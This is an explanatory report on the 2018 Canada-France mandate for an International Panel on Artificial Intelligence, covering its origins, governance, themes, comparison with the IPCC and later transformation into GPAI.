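# The December 2018 mandate for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence

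## How the mandate came about and what kind of document it is

The International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (IPAI) was an expert body that Canada and France proposed to study artificial intelligence (AI) and guide government policy on it. Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, and Mounir Mahjoubi, France's secretary of state for digital affairs, announced the plan on 6 December 2018 at a G7 conference in Montreal. Trudeau's office published the panel's terms on a single web page of about 450 words, most of them under the heading "Proposed Mandate". This page, referred to here as the mandate, is the closest thing the panel had to a founding text in 2018.

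The G7 consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the European Union also takes part. It has no charter and no permanent staff. One member holds the presidency for a year, hosts the meetings and largely sets the agenda. The panel's two sponsors held consecutive presidencies, Canada in 2018 and France from January 2019. This probably helps explain the timing, since a panel announced in the last weeks of Canada's presidency would have a supporter chairing the G7 for the whole of the next year.

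The panel's name recalls the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Two UN bodies, the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme, set up the IPCC in 1988 to assess published research on climate change for governments; it does no research of its own. A single IPCC assessment report takes hundreds of people to produce (Geden, 2025), and governments use the reports as a shared account of the science. French officials in particular admire this arrangement. In remarks for France in December 2025, Barbut (2025) credited the IPCC with combining the world's best science with international legitimacy, and said that many people now wanted to copy it in other fields.

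The new body's name resembles that of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) more closely in French than in English. The Canadian government's French release, CNW's *Le premier ministre annonce un investissement dans l'intelligence artificielle* (2018), calls the new body the "Groupe international d'experts en intelligence artificielle", and the IPCC's French name is "Groupe d'experts intergouvernemental sur l'évolution du climat". But neither the mandate nor the speech in which Trudeau announced it mentions the climate panel.

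### From March to December 2018

Two lines of work led to Montreal, one inside the G7 and the other between Canada and France.

The G7's innovation ministers met in Montreal on 27 and 28 March 2018 and adopted a statement on AI that set out a vision of "human-centric" technology, which later texts repeated. They also agreed to hold a multistakeholder conference in Canada that autumn for companies, researchers, civil society groups and officials. The meeting's official subject was the jobs of the future. AI came into the G7's work that year as an economic matter at least as much as an ethical one, and the mandate shows some signs of this.

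One day later, on 29 March, Emmanuel Macron announced France's national AI strategy at a day of talks and debates in Paris. *Sommet sur l'intelligence artificielle* (Cassard, 2019) recorded the event for the Collège de France. The strategy, "AI for Humanity", followed a report by Cédric Villani, a mathematician and member of parliament, and came with 1.5 billion euros of public money for 2018 to 2022, a little under half of it for research. Bertrand Pailhès, who coordinated the strategy, later told a parliamentary committee that its two main aims were to keep the economic value of AI in France and to have Europe assert its own ethical model against political influence from Asia and commercial influence from North America (Assemblée nationale, *Audition de M. Bertrand Pailhès, coordonnateur national de la stratégie d'intelligence artificielle*, 2019). An international panel suits the second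 aim very well, though it would do little for the first.

The joint proposal came on 7 June 2018, the day before the G7 leaders met in Charlevoix, Quebec. The Government of Canada's *Canada-France Statement on Artificial Intelligence* (2018) called for an "international study group" that could become a global point of reference for research results and good practice in AI. The group would bring together government and outside experts, supported by a small permanent structure. The names at the foot of the text are those of two ministers, Navdeep Bains, responsible for innovation in Canada, and Frédérique Vidal, responsible for research in France, although Trudeau said in December that he and Macron had signed it. Trudeau and Macron had announced the statement themselves, which gave the idea more weight than a ministerial text would normally carry.

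Under the June statement, Canada and France would also set up a task force, which other interested parties might join, to make recommendations on the study group's scope, governance and implementation. The task force would submit a report by the end of the year on how to put the group into practice.

It is unclear what became of that report. None of the mandate, Trudeau's speech or his office's release on the conference mentions the report or the task force. The governments had promised only to share the results within the G7, so the task force may have finished on time without any of its work becoming public. It is also possible that the mandate itself came out of the task force. If so, it deals properly with only one of the three subjects, scope, and contains very little on governance and almost nothing on implementation.

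In November 2018 Macron spoke at UNESCO in Paris to the Internet Governance Forum, a yearly UN meeting on internet policy. In the speech (Macron 2018, *IGF 2018 Speech by French President Emmanuel Macron*), he contrasted a "Californian" internet run by private companies with a Chinese one under state control, and called for a path between them in which governments, companies and civil society would make rules together. He also told the forum that it had to produce more than debate, and proposed attaching it directly to the UN Secretary-General and giving it its own secretariat. The IPAI mandate, announced in Montreal a month later, provides for neither a permanent secretariat nor a clear place in the UN system.

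### The Montreal conference

Bains had announced the one-day conference on 17 October, in the Government of Canada's *Canada to host landmark G7 conference on Artificial Intelligence* (2018). It took place in the offices of Element AI, a Montreal company that built AI tools for businesses, according to a media notice from his ministry, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (2018). NeurIPS, one of the largest AI research conferences, was meeting in Montreal the same week. Creighton's *Highlights From NeurIPS 2018* (2018), published the day the mandate was announced, dealt with racial bias in the algorithms that help decide who gets a loan, a job interview or parole.

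The G7 partners chose the conference's attendees, who numbered about 150 (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, *G7 Multistakeholder Conference on Artificial Intelligence*). They came from companies, universities, civil society and governments. Robert Atkinson of the American think tank ITIF was a panel speaker (ITIF, *G7 Multistakeholder Conference on Artificial Intelligence*, 2018). The theme was "Enabling the Responsible Adoption of AI", and the day included expert presentations and breakout sessions. The public could watch a midday panel discussion and Bains's closing remarks online, but the organisers kept the media out of the plenary and breakout sessions.

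The Canadian government had commissioned outside experts to write discussion papers for the breakout sessions. *Responsabilité en matière d'IA* (Millar, Barron and colleagues, 2018) covered accountability and public trust. Its contributors came from the University of Ottawa, the University of Tokyo and the Canadian research organisation CIFAR, among others. Every page of these papers was marked as a draft for discussion and carried a notice that it did not represent the positions of the G7 or its members.

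Canada and France announced IPAI at a G7 event, but the G7 did not adopt it. In the speech, transcribed as *PM Trudeau announces investment in AI to create over 16,000 jobs*, Trudeau presents the panel as something two countries have agreed on, then invites the other G7 members, the OECD (the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries) and the UN to join. The other five G7 countries had sent people to the event, but their attendance did not commit them to anything.

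The main news that day was funding for SCALE.AI, a group of companies and universities in Quebec working on AI for supply chains. Trudeau announced up to nearly 230 million Canadian dollars for the group and promised more than 16,000 jobs from it. The Quebec government added 60 million. The Prime Minister's release first mentions the panel in the fourth paragraph, after the money, the jobs and the conference itself. It gives sums for SCALE.AI, for Canada's whole programme of such groups and for the national AI research strategy, but none for the panel.

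Some later accounts misidentify who took part. BetaKit's *Canada, France governments announce Declaration of the International Panel on AI* names Cédric O as the French minister in Montreal. O held the post by May 2019, but the release and the speech from the day of the Montreal event both name Mahjoubi.

### What is in the text

The mandate has four parts and opens with a two-sentence mission statement. The panel is to "support and guide the responsible adoption of AI", on a basis that includes economic growth and innovation as well as human rights, diversity and inclusion. It is also to help scientists, companies, civil society groups, governments and international organisations work together across borders. "Responsible adoption" was also the conference's theme. The word matters a little, because adoption concerns the use of a technology and leaves open whether anyone should examine how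 companies build it. Trudeau's office was inconsistent about this and wrote in its release that the panel would guide responsible "development" instead.

A short background section links the panel to the June statement and repeats the ambition of a global point of reference. The "study group" has become a "panel" and has gained a second job, "convening international AI initiatives". Studying a subject and bringing other people's projects together require rather different staff, and the mandate does not indicate which job should come first.

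The longest part of the document sets out the proposed mandate itself. The panel would analyse AI to guide policy, and would produce reports and assessments when its members asked for them. The mandate does not define "assessment", but the IPCC uses the word for an evaluation of existing research, written for policymakers, that adds no new research. The panel could set up working groups. It would also keep track of work in the G7, the G20, the OECD and the UN, look for gaps and try to improve coordination. It would look at AI from six perspectives, from scientific advances to cultural diversity, and the areas it covered would be "refined over time".

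The mandate ends with a provisional list of eight themes, such as the future of work and data privacy. Canada and France offered these "for illustrative purposes" only, as subjects that the panel's activities "could include".

### What kind of document it is

The mandate is not a treaty and is not legally binding. It has no parties, no signatures and no clause on when it takes effect. It also has no ministers' names under it, whereas the June statement had two. Either government could have dropped the plan immediately without breaching any international obligation.

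This alone need not have hurt the panel, since the IPCC does not rest on a treaty of its own either. But two established UN organisations backed the IPCC from the start, and one of them, the World Meteorological Organization, houses its secretariat. IPAI had no parent organisation. In the mandate, the UN and the OECD appear only as places where other people were already doing work on AI that the panel would follow.

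The practical gaps are more serious. The mandate contains no budget, headquarters, start date or list of members. The small permanent structure in the June statement is gone, and nothing replaces it. Some of this is normal for a first announcement, since two governments that hope to recruit others have good reason not to fix the location and budget in advance. But a country deciding in December 2018 whether to join could not have worked out from the mandate what it would pay or when the panel would begin.

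Official statements differed on how far along the panel was. Trudeau told the conference that Canada and France had "agreed to set up" the group, and his office's release described the two countries as already creating it. In the mandate, they are still "seeking to create" it. Mahjoubi was the most careful, and his wording fits the mandate best. In English he was proud to have "laid the groundwork", and the French version of his statement uses the verb "préfigurer", which French officials use for the preparatory stage before an institution exists.

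The press read it the same way. McIntyre (2018), in *Canada and France plan an international panel for ethical AI*, reported "plans" for a panel the next day. So did Engadget's *Canada and France will explore AI ethics with an international panel* (2018), which noted that nobody yet knew which other countries would take part. By May 2019 the Canadian government was also describing the mandate more modestly. The Government of Canada's *Canada and France work with international community to support responsible use* (2019) calls it "a first step toward establishing IPAI", and France's new digital minister was still talking about getting other G7 countries to join.

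The body opened in June 2020 under a different name, the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), with 15 founding members. FCC Singapore's *Launch of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence by 15 Founding Members* traces GPAI to the June 2018 statement. In July 2024, GPAI and the OECD, which had hosted its secretariat, announced that they would merge their work on AI.

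## Who would belong to the panel and who would direct it

Anyone designing an expert panel has to decide early whether its members will be governments, experts or a mix of the two. The choice affects much else, including who picks the topics, who can delay a report and who pays. Canada and France were fairly clear about membership in June 2018 but much vaguer in December.

### From "government experts" to "members"

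Under the June statement, which the Government of Canada published, the study group would consist of "government experts" joined by recognised experts from science, industry and civil society. The group had to be able to "work independently". CIFAR's *Canada and France make historic commitment to inclusive and ethical AI* (2018) shortened this description to an "independent expert group".

The meaning of independence is unclear for a group built around civil servants, who can hardly be independent of the governments that employ them. Perhaps Canada and France wanted to protect the group as a whole from pressure by any one country or company. Even so, the experts could have cited the clause if a minister pressured them.

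Under the December mandate from the office of the Prime Minister of Canada, the panel would rely on "the expertise of the scientific community, industry, civil society and governments". These are the same four groups, with governments now listed last. But relying on people's expertise is a much weaker commitment than giving them a seat, since a panel can rely on scientists by reading their papers. The mandate also drops the independence clause and the small permanent structure that was to support the group.

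The December mandate repeats whole phrases from the June text, including "sharing multidisciplinary analysis, foresight and coordination capabilities", so the drafters presumably had the independence clause in front of them when they left it out. Neither government explained why. The drafters may only have wanted a shorter text, or they may have left the question open for future members, as they did with the budget and headquarters.

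The mandate uses the word "members" only once, where the panel is to produce reports and assessments "at the request of its members". If the members are countries, governments order the reports, and the experts may have to wait for a government's request before studying anything. If the members are individual experts, they set their own agenda and governments have no formal control over them. The mandate also has no rule on whether one member's request is enough or a majority must agree.

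The mandate left this open, and people at the time had different expectations. Engadget reported that Mahjoubi, the French minister at the Montreal announcement, expected G7 and EU states to take part. Two weeks later Miailhe (2018), in *AI & Global Governance*, expected the panel to gather a large, interdisciplinary group of scientists and other experts over time. He also wanted it to include more of civil society than the climate panel had, "without imploding". Both expectations are compatible with the mandate.

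### The structure proposed in May 2019

On 16 May 2019 the two governments set out who would belong to the panel in two published drafts, a fact sheet on its organisation and a declaration for countries to accept. The Canadian version of the fact sheet, the Government of Canada's *International Panel on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), assigns governance to "participating countries", which oversee the structure that experts work within.

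An annual high-level meeting would give the panel strategic direction. The fact sheet does not list who would attend, though in diplomatic usage "high-level" normally means ministers or their deputies. Below it, a steering committee would meet two or three times a year and oversee the panel together with the participating countries. States, industry, the scientific community and civil society would all be represented on the committee, in numbers the fact sheet does not specify. The experts would meet once a year in a "Multistakeholder Experts Group Plenary" to produce a report, and would carry out the panel's work plan through working groups. A secretariat would handle administration and relations with other international bodies.

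This is a real advance on the December mandate, but several of the most important powers are not assigned to anyone. The experts carry out the work plan, but nobody is assigned to write it. The panel "will adopt reports", but it is unclear whether the experts, the steering committee or the ministers would adopt them. There is also no rule on who chooses the experts.

The two governments also published slightly different texts. Canada's fact sheet describes the secretariat as "independent" three times. The French government's English version of the sheet, *International Panel on Artificial Intelligence*, has only "a Secretariat", and its French version, *Groupe international d'experts en intelligence artificielle*, also omits the adjective. The difference could reflect a disagreement or careless editing. Canada left the word out of its own news release that day, which points towards carelessness.

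Describing the secretariat as independent would have offered less protection than it seems to, because its duties are administrative, such as organising meetings and answering letters. Its independence would do nothing to stop a government from interfering with a working group's conclusions. The drafts would have needed a rule about the experts themselves to prevent that.

Another difference in wording may matter more. In both English versions, participating countries commit to "consider and advance" the panel's conclusions, while in the French they commit to "soutenir" (support) them. The commitment was probably meant to keep governments from ignoring the panel, but a government that has to promise its support before seeing a report will want some control over what the report says.

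### What countries would sign up to

The Government of Canada's *Declaration of the International Panel on Artificial Intelligence* sets out the terms for joining. Countries would help to make the panel a global point of reference and follow its terms of reference. They would support the responsible "development, use and adoption" of AI, where the mandate had only adoption. They would also commit to ten shared values, in their own use of AI as well as in the panel's work:

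- A human-centric and ethical approach, grounded in human rights.
- A multistakeholder approach.
- Innovation, growth and well-being.
- The UN's 2030 goals for sustainable development.
- Diversity and inclusion, with a focus on vulnerable and marginalised people.
- Transparency and openness, including open datasets, models and software where possible.
- Trust and accountability, through data protection, digital security and ethical frameworks.
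- Democratic values, among them the rule of law, press freedom and the free market.
- Closing digital divides, especially for developing countries and for women and girls.
- International scientific collaboration.

Violations of most of these values would be hard to prove. The declaration acknowledges that the values may conflict and lets each participant prioritise them "as appropriate". The exception is the commitment to democratic values, which works as a test for membership because a one-party state that censors its press could not honestly accept it. The list does not mention the freedom of the panel's experts to reach their own conclusions.

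The declaration and the governance structure would both come up for review within three years of the launch. This was sensible because AI changes quickly, and it meant that a country unhappy with the arrangements would not have to accept them for long.

By the time the drafts came out, Germany, Italy, India, Japan, the United Kingdom, New Zealand and the European Union had expressed interest, according to the Government of Canada. Together with the two founders, they included every G7 country except the United States, which had objections to the project. India and New Zealand were not among the G7 and EU countries that Mahjoubi had mentioned in December. Science|Business' *Global artificial intelligence research council launches* lists all seven of the interested parties among the founding members of IPAI's successor, GPAI.

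### How much say governments should have

In August 2019, the *Nature* editorial *International AI ethics panel must be independent* called for the group to be "supported and shielded from undue influence". These two demands conflict somewhat, because the support would have to come largely from governments, which, like companies, are among the likelier sources of undue influence. Under the May drafts, both governments and companies would have had representatives on the steering committee.

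The case for including governments anyway is that they have to act on the findings. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI’s Risks*, argue that scientific rigour is not enough to win political acceptance, and that officials who help draft a report are more likely to treat it as a legitimate basis for action. They also value the drafting process itself, because the same officials go on to work on AI policy at home and in other international bodies.

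A large study of farming shows what can go wrong without that acceptance. More than 400 experts worked on the International Assessment of Agricultural Knowledge, Science and Technology for Development between 2005 and 2008, and their reports criticised industrial agriculture. Several countries, including the United States, Australia and Canada, rejected the final assessment. *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues, 2025) attributes the rejection to economic interests and entrenched policy positions rather than to any lack of rigour. AI probably affects at least as many economic interests as farming does.

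Pouget and colleagues acknowledge that government involvement slows the work and can weaken the findings, especially where the science is uncertain and someone has to judge how likely a future scenario is. Critics have accused the climate panel of making overly optimistic predictions for the sake of political compromise. Forecasts about AI are at least as uncertain, so an AI panel would face the same pressure.

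One way to limit the damage is to give governments and experts control over different stages. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) says the climate panel is credible because governments are deeply involved in choosing the experts and setting the scope, while the scientists work independently. Pouget and colleagues would go further for a yearly report on the risks of advanced AI, giving independent academics full editorial control and perhaps having governments endorse the list of questions. They would leave the broader, more political assessment to a separate UN process.

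The UN's committee on atomic radiation, set up in 1955, gives governments less control. They supply data, commission reports and comment on drafts, but do not approve the final reports. Pouget and colleagues doubt that a panel on AI could copy this. Radiation science is fairly stable, and the committee avoids safety standards and the technology's economic benefits. IPAI could not have avoided economics, because its mission statement included economic growth.

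The mandate does not separate the people who direct the panel from the people who write its reports. The May drafts do, but they do not define the limits of that direction.

### The test in practice

GPAI kept most of the May 2019 structure. Under GPAI's *Terms of Reference* (2022), only countries and the European Union can be members. Experts serve as individuals and need not come from a member country. Each member can nominate up to three experts, and other people can nominate themselves, but a council of all the member governments appoints the experts. Experts must declare that they have no conflicts of interest, and every publication must identify whose views it contains. As written, these rules reasonably address the concern raised in Nature.

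GPAI also had two expert centres, in Montreal and Paris, which the May drafts did not mention. Macron announced them in October 2019. According to FCC Singapore, Paris supported two of the working groups and Montreal the others. Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI?* (2024) traces much of GPAI's trouble to this arrangement. In its account, Canada and France had wanted an independent institution led by the two of them, and they organised all the substantive work through the centres. Other countries, and even the OECD, had no clear way to contribute. Members saw the founders as in control and felt little ownership of the results.

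The Brookings piece calls for some caution because it argues for GPAI's merger with the OECD and dates the Canadian and French G7 presidencies a year too early. But GPAI's own records are consistent with its main complaint. GPAI (2024) records that when members discussed the partnership's future in early 2024, one of their four priorities was to "ensure the operations serve the Members of the partnership". Members would have had little reason to ask for this if they thought it was already happening.

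Most member governments had a vote in the council but very little part in the work, so membership alone did not produce the commitment that Pouget and colleagues hope for. Neither side of the argument about independence had quite anticipated this problem. Brookings does not describe any case of a government changing what the experts had written.

Money made things worse because, as Brookings explains, it is nearly impossible for one government to fund a centre that belongs to another. The two-centre design therefore prevented other members from making contributions that might have given them a stake. Governments could more easily fund the secretariat at the OECD, but not all of them had foreseen that it would need their money. To attract members, the organisers had let countries expect that contributions would be minimal, voluntary or in kind. This helped membership rise from 15 to 29 in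 four years, but it also left the budget uncertain and led to frequent staff turnover.

Brookings estimates that a new international body of this kind needs at least 5 to 7 million US dollars a year, guaranteed for five years. At GPAI's launch, Canada had promised up to 15 million Canadian dollars over five years, or 3 million a year, and the other members' contributions were still unknown, according to WBC-RTI's *Global artificial intelligence research council launches*. By 2022 GPAI expected its members to fund the secretariat in equal shares unless the council made an exception. Equal shares fit the principle that members have an equal say, but they require Slovenia to pay as much as the United States.

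The agreement between Canada, France and the OECD on hosting the secretariat was due to end in December 2023, and GPAI members failed to negotiate a replacement that year. They extended it by six months and considered moving the secretariat out of the OECD, but chose to merge GPAI with the OECD's work on AI. Under the merger plan, the centres in Montreal and Paris, and a newer one in Tokyo, remained nationally funded but lost their special position. They can propose and lead projects, and they attend the plenary, the main decision-making body, as observers.

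The experts also lost influence. In GPAI's early years, they and other non-government representatives held six of the eleven seats on its steering committee, according to GPAI's public guide, although ministers made the final decisions. By November 2022 they held six of twelve seats. Since the merger, the steering group has only prepared decisions for the plenary, where the chairs of the expert working groups can speak but not vote. A report can carry GPAI's name only if the governments in the plenary approve it.

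## What the panel would study and publish

The mandate is more specific about the panel's subjects than about its members. According to the office of the Prime Minister of Canada, the panel would aim to cover AI and its effects "in a global and comprehensive manner" by considering six perspectives:

- Advances in science and technology
- Economic transformation
- Human rights, and whether AI respects them
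- Society and the collective
- Geopolitical developments
- Cultural diversity

The text ends with eight possible themes for the panel's work:

- How organisations collect data, and who has access to it
- Who controls data, and how to protect privacy
- Trust in AI
- Whether people accept and adopt AI
- The future of work
- Governance, the law and the justice system
- Human rights and responsible AI
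- Equity, responsibility and the public good

The drafters apparently wanted the panel to examine each subject from all six perspectives, which is ambitious for a body with no budget. A report on the future of work would then have to cover wages and productivity, the rights of workers whose employers monitor them with AI, and perhaps people whose language the software handles badly.

The eight themes are illustrative, and future members could have replaced all of them without changing the mandate. The mandate also provides for "working group(s) or other multistakeholder mechanisms", whose only named purpose is to share information. It does not link any group to a theme, so the panel might have had any number of groups, or none.

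The themes do not match the perspectives very well. Economic transformation and human rights have obvious counterparts among the themes, but geopolitics and cultural diversity have none. More surprisingly, no theme covers what AI systems can do or how quickly they are improving. All eight are about how people govern AI, supply it with data or live with it, and those questions are hard to answer without some view of where the technology is going. Scientific advances come first among the perspectives, but a panel recruited from the themes alone would probably have consisted mostly of lawyers and economists.

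### How eight themes became six topics

The organisational fact sheet that the Government of Canada published in May 2019 has six example topics for reports. Most are recognisably the old themes:

| Theme in the mandate, December 2018 | Report topic in the fact sheet, May 2019 |
|---|---|
| Data Collection and Access | Data and Privacy |
| Data Control and Privacy | Data and Privacy |
| Trust in AI | Trust in AI |
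| Acceptance and Adoption of AI | Use and Adoption of AI |
| Future of Work | Future of work |
| Governance, Laws and Justice | Governance, Law and Justice |
| Responsible AI and Human Rights | AI and Human Rights |
| Equity, Responsibility and Public Good | None |

The title of the merged data theme mentions only the concern of the people whom the data describe, which is control and privacy. It leaves out collection and access, which are about who can get data to build AI systems. Those issues matter most to companies and researchers, who often want the opposite of what the people described by the data want.

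"Equity, Responsibility and Public Good" may have been dropped just to tidy the list of themes, since another theme already covered responsible AI. The draft declaration that the Government of Canada published the same day also has a good deal on inclusion and the equitable sharing of benefits, but as values for countries to uphold rather than subjects for experts to examine, like those in the fact sheet. Without the equity theme, no planned report was clearly about who gains and who loses from AI, although the reports on work and human rights could have covered part of that question.

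One of the smaller changes, from "acceptance" to "use", is an improvement, because "acceptance" suggests that the public's reluctance is a problem for the panel to solve, whereas "use" is neutral. The fact sheet also provides for reports on "AI developments" alongside the six topics, which at least allows the panel to cover the technology itself.

The fact sheet gives governance, innovation and development as examples of working groups. These do not match the report topics, so it is unclear which group would have written about privacy or jobs. "Development" might mean building AI systems or helping poorer countries, and the declaration uses the word in both senses. The French government's version uses "développement", which is equally ambiguous.

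When GPAI launched in June 2020, its expert projects covered yet another set of themes: responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation (Byrd, 2020, *2019 G7 Biarritz Summit Final Compliance Report*). The mandate's list includes topics similar to the first three but nothing like commercialisation, though the panel's mission statement did include innovation and economic growth.

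### Safety and military use

Neither the eight themes nor the six topics of 2019 include safety failures in advanced AI systems, such as a system that behaves well in testing and later does something dangerous that its developers did not intend. The G7 had already raised the general subject at the Charlevoix summit in June 2018, where, as Byrd records, the leaders committed to promoting research that addressed accountability, safety, bias and potential misuse. Canada hosted that summit, so its officials knew the language when they left it out of the mandate six months later.

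Of the topics in the mandate's list, safety would most likely have come under "trust in AI". That is not a very good fit, because people's trust in a system doesn't always match how safe it is. A report on trust could easily have consisted of opinion surveys.

Safety came up again at the Global Forum on AI for Humanity, held in Paris in October 2019 with nearly 450 participants from 24 countries, most of them academics. In CNRS Le Journal's *Un forum mondial pour une intelligence artificielle responsable*, Malik Ghallab, one of the organisers, said that speakers would cover risks including those to safety, security and confidentiality, and that the forum's recommendations would serve as the first agenda for GPAI's working groups. This could have made the actual programme wider than the mandate's themes. But most of Ghallab's examples were technologies already in use, such as automated factories,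 high-frequency trading and software that helps people make decisions. He did not discuss how more advanced systems might fail.

The themes also leave out military use, although Wired reported that the group would discuss it. The "geopolitical developments" perspective would have allowed a report on the subject, but it is unclear whether anyone would have asked for one, since governments with large military AI programmes had little reason to invite outside experts to examine them.

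### Reports and other tasks

The mandate's one sentence on publications has the panel write "reports and assessments" when its members ask for them. It does not specify a schedule, the intended readers, or whether the reports will be public. The drafters probably assumed they would be public, since the panel was supposed to become a global point of reference.

The need for a request is a more serious limitation. Under the mandate, the panel is also meant to provide "foresight", but it cannot easily warn governments about problems they have not noticed or would prefer to ignore if it has to wait for requests. Such warnings are arguably the most useful thing an expert body can produce.

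The Government of Canada's fact sheet partly fixes this. The experts would report every year without being asked. Countries would also promise to "consider and advance" the panel's conclusions, whereas the mandate doesn't cover what happens after a report comes out. The promise is fairly weak. A government could "consider" a report by having an official read it, and "advance" could mean anything from passing a law to mentioning the report in a speech. The fact sheet sets no deadline for a response and doesn't require a country to explain why it has rejected a finding.

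Under the fact sheet, the panel would also "showcase key achievements in AI", which fits badly with its other tasks. Readers have good reason to be suspicious when the same body both promotes a technology and assesses it. The fact sheet includes no matching task of publicising failures.

The panel's remaining tasks were to monitor work on AI elsewhere, find gaps and "maximise coordination". A few competent staff could do the monitoring. Coordination would have been much harder, because the G7, the G20, the OECD and the UN all answer to their own members, and the mandate gave the panel no authority over them. At most, it could have pointed out where two organisations were duplicating work.

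In the draft declaration, the participating countries themselves monitor and coordinate "through IPAI". This is more realistic, since the same governments belong to most of the other organisations and can change what those organisations do.

The OECD was already doing much of the monitoring by the time GPAI opened. In February 2020 it had launched an AI Policy Observatory, which Global Government Forum's *US abandons boycott of global AI partnership* (2020) describes as a platform for sharing and shaping public policies on AI.

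### Studying AI or steering policy

Under Canada's June 2018 joint statement with France, the proposed group would analyse "scientific, technical and socioeconomic information" to understand developments in AI and identify the consequences of their use. The word "policy" does not appear in that statement, but under the December mandate the panel would conduct analysis "in order to guide AI policy development".

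"Guide" could mean that the panel would set out the evidence and leave governments to draw conclusions, compare the likely effects of different policies, or recommend one. The mandate has no equivalent of the climate panel's rule of policy neutrality, which would have ruled out recommending a policy. Asked whether the work might one day lead to rules, Mahjoubi said "it's possible", Wired reported.

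The ambiguity remained when the G7 leaders met in Biarritz in August 2019. Their joint text on digital technology, which Byrd quotes, commits them to keep exploring ways to understand and share research results and best practices on AI, and to bring together international AI initiatives. This is close to the mandate's description of the panel, but the text does not name the panel or mention guiding policy. At the same summit, according to Brookings, France said the new body would have a "long-term role in proposing guidelines" for AI development.

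Even the joint text was open to different readings. Byrd's team at the University of Toronto, which grades G7 members on whether they keep their promises, took "bringing together" initiatives to mean working towards international norms and standards. It gave every member full marks. The evidence for the United States included a White House summit on how federal agencies could adopt AI. Since a government could meet the commitment in this way, the commitment does not settle much about an international panel.

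The United States was the only G7 member that refused to back the project. Drawing on Wired's reporting from early 2020, Biometric Update's *U.S. pushes back against international AI regulation efforts* reports that Lynne Parker, then the US deputy chief technology officer, feared the group would be "too heavy-handed". She called it unethical to hamper AI so much that people no longer wanted to use it, and she expected the group to duplicate the OECD's work. Bloomberg (2020) reported a related American concern that the group would conflict with the OECD's framework for AI.

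The panel could not regulate companies, and its recommendations would not have been legally binding, so the first objection looks overstated on the mandate alone. But non-binding advice can still shape laws, and the French reply did little to reassure anyone worried about regulation. Cédric O, Mahjoubi's successor, said he sympathised with the concern about slowing American companies. He then argued that Western countries needed common rules to avoid a Chinese model in which the state uses AI to control its population, according to The Next Web's *US joins G7 AI alliance to counter China's influence* (2020). An American official could reasonably have concluded that France wanted the group to help produce such rules. French and Canadian officials had also hoped their expert council would be a prototype for global cooperation on AI policy, as Science|Business' *France and Canada move forward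 with plans for global AI expert council* (2019) reported.

Parker's point about duplication was stronger. The OECD's AI principles, which 42 countries adopted in May 2019, covered much of the same material as the panel's draft declaration. Under the mandate, the panel would avoid duplication by looking for gaps, but Canada and France never published a list of the gaps they had found.

The United States joined on 28 May 2020. Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief technology officer, attributed this to negotiations and changes in the group's scope. He said in Manufacturing Business Technology's *US Joins International AI Panel* that American negotiators had pressed hard to establish that the group "would not be a standard-setting or policy-making body". The mandate had never given the panel the power to do either, so the Americans probably obtained only a narrower reading of "guide". They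 also supported placing the secretariat at the OECD and suggested the OECD principles as the partnership's foundation, which addressed Parker's second objection fairly directly.

Besides the change of scope, another reason was that Kratsios wanted democracies to agree on shared principles to counter China's use of AI for surveillance. Bloomberg reported that he thought the Covid-19 pandemic had made this more urgent. O had made much the same argument about China in January, so the two sides were closer to agreeing on the group's purpose, though they still disagreed about rules.

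The confusion persisted despite the American condition. According to Brookings, the experts who joined GPAI believed they would make policy recommendations and take part in international policymaking. The United States and some large European countries insisted that governments should make policy, through places like the OECD and the European Commission. They wanted GPAI to produce practical tools for carrying out policies that governments had already chosen, under the slogan "from policy to practice".

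The mandate, which Brookings quotes as the original ambition, supports the experts' reading better than the governments'. Apart from the sharing of best practices, little in it supports the governments' version. But by 2020 the mandate was no longer the agreed text, and people who joined because of the original idea may not have realised how much the negotiations had changed it.

Brookings says the mismatch frustrated experts and produced too few useful results. Meanwhile, the OECD and its own network of experts produced a definition of AI, a scheme for classifying AI systems and a programme for tracking AI incidents. Governments can use these technical products in making policy, and a panel under the 2018 mandate could have worked on all of them without settling whether its role was to study AI or to guide policy.

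## How closely the mandate followed the climate panel

Mahjoubi, the French minister at the Montreal announcement, said the new panel would take the IPCC as its model. Others quickly picked up the comparison. Eline Chivot wrote that week in *French Proposal for an “IPCC of AI”* that France was using the conference to win countries over to the idea. The mandate doesn't mention the comparison, but the French government's acronym for the new panel, G2IA, suggests it, since the IPCC's French acronym is GIEC.

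It is unclear which government first made the comparison. Brookings credits Canada with wanting a counterpart to the IPCC. *Making Sense of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2019 paper by Kohler, Oberholzer and Zahn for the Swiss think tank foraus, points instead to Macron's speech to the Internet Governance Forum in November 2018.

Probably by coincidence, the announcement also came on the thirtieth anniversary of the UN resolution that endorsed the IPCC. The General Assembly adopted that resolution, *Protection of global climate for present and future generations of mankind* (1988), on 6 December 1988.

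### What the IPCC's rules require

The IPCC works under a short set of principles and a much longer set of procedures. The principles, which the IPCC (1998) approved in Vienna, allow any member country of the UN or the World Meteorological Organization to take part.

*Understanding lessons from the IPCC to inform AMR panel* (Hannah Hughes, 2025) describes how this works in practice, to advise people designing a similar panel on drug-resistant infections. The IPCC has 195 member governments, whose delegates meet twice a year. They elect a bureau of experts to lead each assessment, and unpaid authors write it in three working groups. The secretariat has only 15 staff and plays no direct part in producing the reports.

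Under the IPCC's *Procedures for the Preparation, Review, Acceptance, Adoption, Approval and Publication* (1999), governments "accept" a full report if they consider it comprehensive, objective and balanced, without going through it line by line, but "approve" its Summary for Policymakers only after discussing and agreeing on every line. They aim for consensus, and a government that still disagrees can ask the IPCC to record its view.

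| | IPCC | The mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Founders | Two UN bodies, with the General Assembly's endorsement | Canada and France |
| Members | 195 governments | Undefined |
| Purpose | Assess knowledge of climate change, its impacts and possible responses | Analyse AI to guide policy and adoption; coordinate work elsewhere |
| Stance on policy | Neutral | Guides policy development |
| Evidence used | Existing research, mostly published and peer-reviewed | No rule |
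| Review | One round by experts, then one by governments and experts | No rule |
| Approval of reports | Governments accept the full report and approve the summary line by line | No rule |
| Working groups | Three: physical science, impacts and adaptation, mitigation | Number and subjects left open |
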